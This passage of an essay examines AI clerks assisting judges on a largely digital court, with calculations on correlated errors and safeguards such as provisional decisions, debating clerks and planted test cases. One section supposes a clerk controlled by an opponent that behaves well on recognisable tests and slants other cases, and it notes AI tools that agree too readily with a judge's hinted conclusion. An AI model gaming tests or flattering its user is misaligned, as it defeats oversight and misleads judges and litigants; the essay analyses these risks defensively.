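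In one study, Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behavior. It was better at preventing crime than the judges it imitated, perhaps because it reproduced their usual practice without the influence of irrelevant details. An AI clerk that imitated a judge could therefore sometimes come closer to the choice she would make if fully informed than her own decision does at the end of a tiring day.

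Advice can also affect judges without telling them anything new. In Kentucky, judges could already see risk predictions when the state began recommending lenient bail for lower-risk defendants. The evidence suggests that the recommendations still influenced judges by protecting them from blame. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation will look careless if that person is arrested again, while a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it. Kentucky judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

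### Why a draft may be harder to reject

*Man and machine* concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest judges over-rely on risk scores, and that this should calm fears about automation bias. That conclusion is reasonable for risk scores, but much less reassuring about AI clerks.

Judges may reject scores because the scores aren't very good. In the earlier model, a judge studies fewer cases when the advice is more likely to match what she would choose after studying the case. If a score always gives an answer but matches her informed choice only 60% of the time, she should study 40% of her cases. If a draft matches it 95% of the time, the same judge, with the same habits and values, should study only 5%. Her frequent overrides of the score would then show that she had noticed its limits, not that she was especially independent.

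A bail judge also has information that the score doesn't include. She can see whether the defendant seems sorry or has a gang tattoo, and she has her own views on punishment and deterrence, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't address. An AI clerk, however, may have read far more of the file than she has, and its draft covers every question she has to answer.

A score is also easier to reject than a finished opinion. The judge only has to change the amount of bail, whereas rejecting an opinion may mean writing another one. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the draft favours the wrong side. Switching sides would raise her chance of being right from 40% to 60%, which is worth 0.2B to her if a correct result is worth B. If the effort of writing a new opinion outweighs that gain, she will sign a draft that she thinks is probably wrong. In a bail case, switching takes almost no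 effort, so she would override the score.

An AI clerk could remove most of this burden by writing the opposite opinion on request. But the judge would have to doubt the first draft before she asked, and a draft, unlike a score of 4 out of 6, comes with arguments meant to settle her doubts.

Fear of blame is the one reason judges might feel freer to reject an AI clerk's draft than a risk score, at least in courts that, unlike China's, don't monitor disagreement with the AI. Lawyers and reporters may find out that a judge ignored a risk score, especially if the defendant commits a serious crime. If a draft stays in chambers, she won't be criticized for rejecting it, and she can't publicly use it to excuse a decision that followed it.

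## Arrangements meant to keep a reserved seat independent

When one judge on a panel signs a bad draft, the others can outvote her. This protection depends on the judges making different mistakes, so it weakens if they all rely on the same AI clerk.

### Three judges who share a clerk

Suppose three human judges hear cases with two possible results, one of which is right. Each judge is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

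0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Suppose the judges now share one AI clerk that is right 90% of the time. Each judge follows it with probability 0.9 and otherwise decides alone, as accurately as before.

- When the clerk is right, each judge is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. The majority is right with probability 0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 = 0.999.
- When the clerk is wrong, a judge can be right only by deciding alone, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The majority is right with probability 0.08³ + 3 × 0.08² × 0.92 = 0.018.

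Overall, the majority is right in 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.018, or 90.1% of cases.

The panel's average accuracy barely moves, from 89.6% to 90.1%. But in 1,000 cases the clerk makes 100 mistakes. Independent judges would decide about 90 of those cases correctly, while judges who share the clerk get only about two right. The same formulas show what happens if only some of the judges use it:

| Judges who use the clerk | Majority right in all cases | Majority right when the clerk is wrong |
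| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| One | 92.5% | 66.6% |
| Two | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| Three | 90.1% | 1.8% |

The most accurate panel has one judge who uses the AI clerk and two who don't, because a second judge who uses it mostly votes the same way as the first. Adding one judge who avoids the clerk to two who use it still slightly improves the panel's accuracy, even though the clerk is more accurate than she is. This is a good argument for reserving a seat for a human on a digital court, provided the other two judges sometimes disagree.

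*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a more general result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, but its correlated failures can leave everyone worse off than less precise, independent evaluators would.

The calculation probably overstates how well independent judges would do, since cases that mislead software often mislead people too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) recombined more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When one person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, a second person breaking the tie rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Even if independent judges were right only half the time in cases the clerk gets wrong, sharing the clerk would cut the majority's accuracy in those cases from 50% to under 1%.

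### What one judge has time to read

A human judge needs time to form an independent view. Suppose, with invented figures, that she takes part in 500 cases a year, has 1,600 hours for them and needs 12 hours to read an average record. Reading every record would take 6,000 hours. She could read 133 records in full, or 27% of them, with no time left for hearings, discussion or writing. If she divided her time equally, each case would get 3.2 hours.

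### Deciding before the draft arrives

The cheapest protection is for the judge to record a provisional decision before she sees the clerk's draft, much as Quebec's optional checklist suggests.

Schlegel, in *The Order of Work*, proposes building a similar sequence into court software. The system first checks deadlines and citations, then stops until a reviewer certifies an initial analysis of the case. After that, it offers timelines, summaries and a neutral bench memo. The drafting tools stay locked until the judge has reviewed the record and set a direction.

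A law clerk or central staff can certify the analysis, though, so the certificate doesn't show that the judge formed a view before reading the memo. Schlegel also wants a model trained on the court's earlier opinions to check each draft for consistency. That would help an ordinary court avoid contradicting itself by accident, but on a mostly digital court, most of those opinions would come from digital judges, and every check would remind the human judge how the digital judges had decided.

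There is decent evidence, though not from judges, that deciding before seeing the AI's advice works. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites studies in which this reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations. But experts who decided first also made less use of AI advice when the AI was more accurate than they were.

People in Berger and colleagues' data were similarly stubborn. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted a person's initial judgment, and people switched only 34% of the time. In about 13 of every 100, the AI was wrong to contradict them, and they kept their own answer 80% of the time. A judge who behaved this way would keep her real authority but reject about two-thirds of the clerk's useful corrections.

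To avoid this waste, the researchers propose that a person and an AI decide separately, with a second person settling any disagreement. In their data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. But when the AI was wrong, it was 11.89 points less accurate, so it is poorly suited to a seat meant to catch the AI's mistakes. The second person was also needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. At those rates, another human judge would have to settle 110 to 245 of the 500 cases.

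A provisional decision can also become a formality. A judge who skims the briefs and types "affirm" has unlocked the draft without deciding much.

An AI clerk limited to search and checking gives the judge no recommendation. Martin and her co-author Daniel Ho give an example of what such a search can do. In a 43-page appendix to a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed federal offices whose holders the president could remove only for cause. An AI system searched more than 60,000 pages of federal law in under an hour and found 93% of the officials on his list, plus at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One of the additions was the head of a housing agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade after the dissent.

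Search tools could also save the judge time. In the Stanford trial of default judgments, AI assistance cut review time by about a quarter. If a search tool cut the time needed to read a whole record by the same share, which is a big assumption, the judge could read about 180 records a year instead of 133.

However, a search tool still determines what the judge sees. Martin and Ho asked an AI agent to analyse 88,800 public comments on the withdrawal of some environmental rules. It produced a useful memo in 18 minutes, but it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A judge who read only the memo would not have known how much was missing. A judge needs to see the searches as well as the results, and to know enough about the case to think of a search the agent didn't try.

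Courts may also disagree about which uses are safe. The Decoder reports that in the Pakistani trial, trained judges asked fewer broad legal questions and used the AI more for editing and summarising. That makes sense if the main danger is the AI inventing law. But summarising also involves choosing which facts to include, so a court more worried about whether judges keep real authority might prefer them to use AI to find sources and then read those sources themselves.

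### Two clerks instead of one

A judge could instruct two AI clerks to argue opposite sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) with non-experts who had to choose between two statements about little-known scientific developments. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI was assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

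A bench memo with a recommendation is closer to a single advocate than to a debate. In an experiment on COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that a single advocate could make people more confident in wrong answers. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after hearing one advocate and by 9.9% after a debate.

Still, 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier research in which judges who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. In court, AI clerks would often have such information, because they have read a record that the judge hasn't. But both clerks may be the same model, and if it treats a defendant's circumstances as legally irrelevant, neither clerk will mention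 them. Most appeals already have lawyers on both sides, so a second AI clerk would probably help most when one party has no lawyer.

Groups of people did better still, reaching 65.3% in Carro and colleagues' experiment when some votes counted more than others. A court with only one human seat can't use that method.

Using AI clerks from different suppliers is meant to prevent shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, suggests that this may not help much. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Mistakes were even more similar among more accurate models, including those from different companies.

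*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the answers had probably appeared in the models' training data, which makes these figures less reliable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, since one would expect many models to get a hard question wrong. The choice of baseline matters for deciding whether the industry lacks diversity, but a judge with two AI clerks mainly needs to know how often both will be wrong.

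Suppose a judge has two AI clerks, each wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and she studies only the cases where they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 180 cases and are both wrong in ten. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.75, they disagree in only 45 and are both wrong in about 78. The judge then has fewer cases to study, but she gets no warning about more than three-quarters of either clerk's mistakes.

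In the experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), always showing people a second opinion reduced over-reliance but led them to reject more good advice. Letting them ask for a colleague's opinion sometimes avoided this problem, but a judge who finds the first draft convincing may never ask. A second product may also contain the same models as the first. Learned Hand's clerk, for example, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters (2026).

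### Human clerks and fewer cases

Human clerks could read the records the judge doesn't have time to read. The time budget requires 6,000 hours of reading, of which she can do 1,600. The remaining 4,400 hours are enough work for three full-time clerks. A human would then have read every record, though in most cases not the judge who votes. Clerks she picks herself also bring different habits of thought and leave after a year or two. Apart from the salaries, the main difficulty is keeping them from quietly using AI. Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT even though his chambers had banned it.

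A smaller docket would let the judge do more of the reading herself, and there is good evidence that judges use such time well. In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars to two of its six magistrates' court districts, chosen for the location of their court buildings. The appointments cut each civil judge's caseload there by about 14%. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, compared 2,085 small claims from before and after the change, across all six districts.

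Judges with fewer cases heard more witnesses, wrote fuller opinions and issued fewer summary judgments. Plaintiffs also became at least 18% more likely to win everything they asked for. Engel and Weinshall also cite research in which US federal judges with heavy caseloads gave sentences below the guideline range less often, apparently to save time. A busy judge might accept an AI clerk's recommendation for the same reason.

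None of the Israeli judges had an AI clerk, though. In Aghion and Tirole's model, halving the effort of studying a case would only raise the share of cases that the judge with the strong clerk decides herself from 7% to 14%. Cutting her caseload of 500 by 14% would raise the share of records she has time to read from 27% to 31%. To read every record, she could take only 133 cases, so the court would need almost four human judges to handle all 500. Without the extra judges, digital judges would take the other 367. The digital judges could also give her the 133 least important cases, unless the court assigned cases at random or reserved certain kinds for humans.

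### Testing the clerk and the judge

With a normal docket, the judge could still read a random sample of records in full before seeing the clerk's recommendations. Reading 50 would take 600 hours and leave about 2.2 hours for each of the other 450 cases. A large slant would be hard to miss, since she should expect to disagree with the clerk in about 20 of the 50 cases if congruence is 0.6, but in only two or three if it is 0.95.

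She could easily miss a smaller slant. She should expect five disagreements a year from a clerk with congruence of 0.9, but a clerk with congruence of 0.95 would produce five or more by chance in about one year in ten.

Random checks on judges' decisions can achieve very little. For almost 15 years, staff attorneys at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5–10% of draft decisions and told judges about legal errors before the decisions went out. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They blame the programme's design, because the board also used the reviews to measure its own accuracy, which conflicted with correcting errors.

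According to Stanford University (2019), the board advertised an accuracy rate of 94%, which David Ames, one of the researchers, called "an essentially arbitrary number". The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, later found that the board still sampled drafts every month but hadn't fully assessed why common errors happened. A judge who samples her own cases has more reason to look for mistakes, as long as nobody uses her results to score the court.

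A court could also give the judge test cases with known errors. Some evidence suggests that imperfect machines keep people alert. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, with the gains coming mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a glitch that showed child welfare staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

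Nobody should plant errors in live cases, so the court would have to plant them in old ones, mix these into the judge's queue, and identify them before she signs. One test case a month would give her 12 mistakes a year to find, compared with about one a year in the earlier example of a very accurate clerk. Reading the test cases would take 144 hours a year, or 9% of her time. If she caught nine of the 12 mistakes, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so the tests are more useful as practice than as measurement. They also contain only the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant.

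Publishing how often each judge departs from the clerk's recommendation costs almost nothing, but the number is easy to misread. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) describes bail judges in a US city who overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. In the journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, report that most judges' overrides were no better than random. (The study measured misconduct before trial, which isn't all that a bail judge has to consider.)

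A high departure rate doesn't prove good judgment. The independent judge in the first calculation, who is right 80% of the time, would depart from the 90%-accurate clerk in 260 of 1,000 cases and be right in only 80 of them. A judge who tossed a coin would depart in 500 cases and be right in 50, so a league table based on departure rates would rank the coin-tossing judge as more independent.

Publishing how often each judge departs from the AI clerk's recommendations could make judges less independent, because a judge might follow the clerk to avoid having to explain a departure. A recommendation can also protect a bail judge from blame, as in Kentucky, where Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Comparing judges' provisional and final decisions, as suggested earlier, would be more informative than publishing departure rates.

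### Who controls the clerk

Most of these arrangements are designed on the assumption that the clerk's mistakes are unintentional. But if the clerk is controlled by the people the human judge is meant to check, they could make it work perfectly in any case that looks like a test and favour their side in the rest.

Martin and Ho want court contracts to limit suppliers' ability to give judges a different product from everyone else's. They recall that Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app with phantom cars. They also say that an AI company with a case before a judge shouldn't be able to revise its strategy after reading her prompts.

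One proposal is for the judiciary to run a testing environment where judges could compare several companies' models. The contracts would forbid suppliers from keeping judges' data and require them to give notice of important changes to a model. Stanford runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people with a small staff and model costs of tens of thousands of dollars a month. A court could instead build its own model, as South Korea's Supreme Court is doing for sentencing at a cost of more than $7 million.

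A court can control the environment an AI tool runs in without controlling the model. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) keeps users' data in its own protected cloud, but the tool they use there is based on ChatGPT, according to NCSC's *AI sandbox*.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence, calls for judicial oversight of any new technology in the courts, according to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*. On a mostly digital court, however, the digital majority would control that oversight, so the human judge would need her own budget and the right to choose her clerk.

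An AI clerk that the judge controls can agree with her too readily. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warns that if a prompt hints at a conclusion, AI tools tend to build an argument for it. Martin and Ho saw an extreme case, in which a model accepted an invented holding in a question and reasoned from it. The judge would be free of the digital majority's influence, but her clerk might only restate her first guess in better prose.

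The judge might do better with an older model that runs on her own computers and that nobody else can update. It could still have a general slant, but nobody could have adjusted it for a dispute that arose after its release. It would also be weaker than her colleagues' software, which might help keep her alert if Dell'Acqua's result applies to judges.

The table compares the arrangements, including how each would hold up if an opponent controlled the clerk.

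| Arrangement | Best evidence | Main cost | If an opponent controls the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional decision first | Experiments outside courts | Time, and good advice ignored | Works if she has read the record herself |
| Search and checking only | Trials of legal research and review | She does the analysis herself | The clerk can hide a document or precedent |
| Clerks on opposite sides | Experiments with non-experts | Two memos to read | Both can leave out the same point |
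| Different suppliers | Comparisons of models' errors | A second contract | Helps if the opponent controls only one |
| Judge's own choice of clerk | Mostly theory | Money and technical staff | Removes the opponent, if she can verify the model |
| Human clerks | Studies of US Supreme Court clerks | About three salaries | Works if they don't use the same AI |
| Smaller docket | Israeli natural experiment | Up to four judges instead of one | Works if the opponent doesn't choose her cases |
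| Random full readings | Disappointing results at the veterans' board | 600 hours for 50 cases | Works if the clerk can't tell which cases she will read |
| Test cases | Studies of recruiters and child-welfare staff | 144 hours for 12 cases | Fails if the clerk can recognise the tests |
| Published departure rates | Studies of bail judges | Almost nothing | Gives the opponent a number to use against her |

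The arrangements that hold up best against a hostile AI clerk mostly have a human read the record without the clerk's help, and they also take the most time.

### The case against refusing help

A judge can make herself independent of an AI clerk by not using one. The objection is that she would then be slower and less informed than everyone else in the courtroom, and therefore easier to ignore. She would still fully control her own vote, but she would have little influence over what the court decides. Digital judges could agree on a result within minutes of the hearing. If her dissent arrived six weeks later and missed a precedent they had all considered, they would have little reason to reply to it.

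Martin and Ho argue that in today's courts, a ban on AI in chambers would widen the knowledge gap between judges and litigants, because litigants will keep using AI whatever judges do. Judges who never use such systems would also struggle to question a party's AI research, such as its choice of search terms. And a ban might not stop a curious judge from trying a chatbot on her own phone. AI could also increase the courts' workload if companies that buy old debts use it to file more lawsuits, as Worledge and colleagues expect they may.

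This is a strong argument against refusing all help, and it fits the finding that a panel does best when one of its judges uses the clerk. It is a weaker argument for reading the clerk's draft before deciding, because the judge can use AI to find precedents and check citations without asking it who should win.

The three-judge calculation also gives a rough idea of how accurate she needs to be when she decides alone. Suppose her two colleagues follow the clerk 90% of the time, as before. If she is right at least 71% of the time, the panel is at least as accurate on average as it would be if she followed the clerk too. It would also correct about 11% of the clerk's mistakes instead of 2%. Below 71%, the panel loses average accuracy in exchange for that check on the clerk. A judge who spends 3.2 hours on each of 500 cases may well fall below that level, while one who takes 133 cases and reads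 every record is more likely to stay above it.
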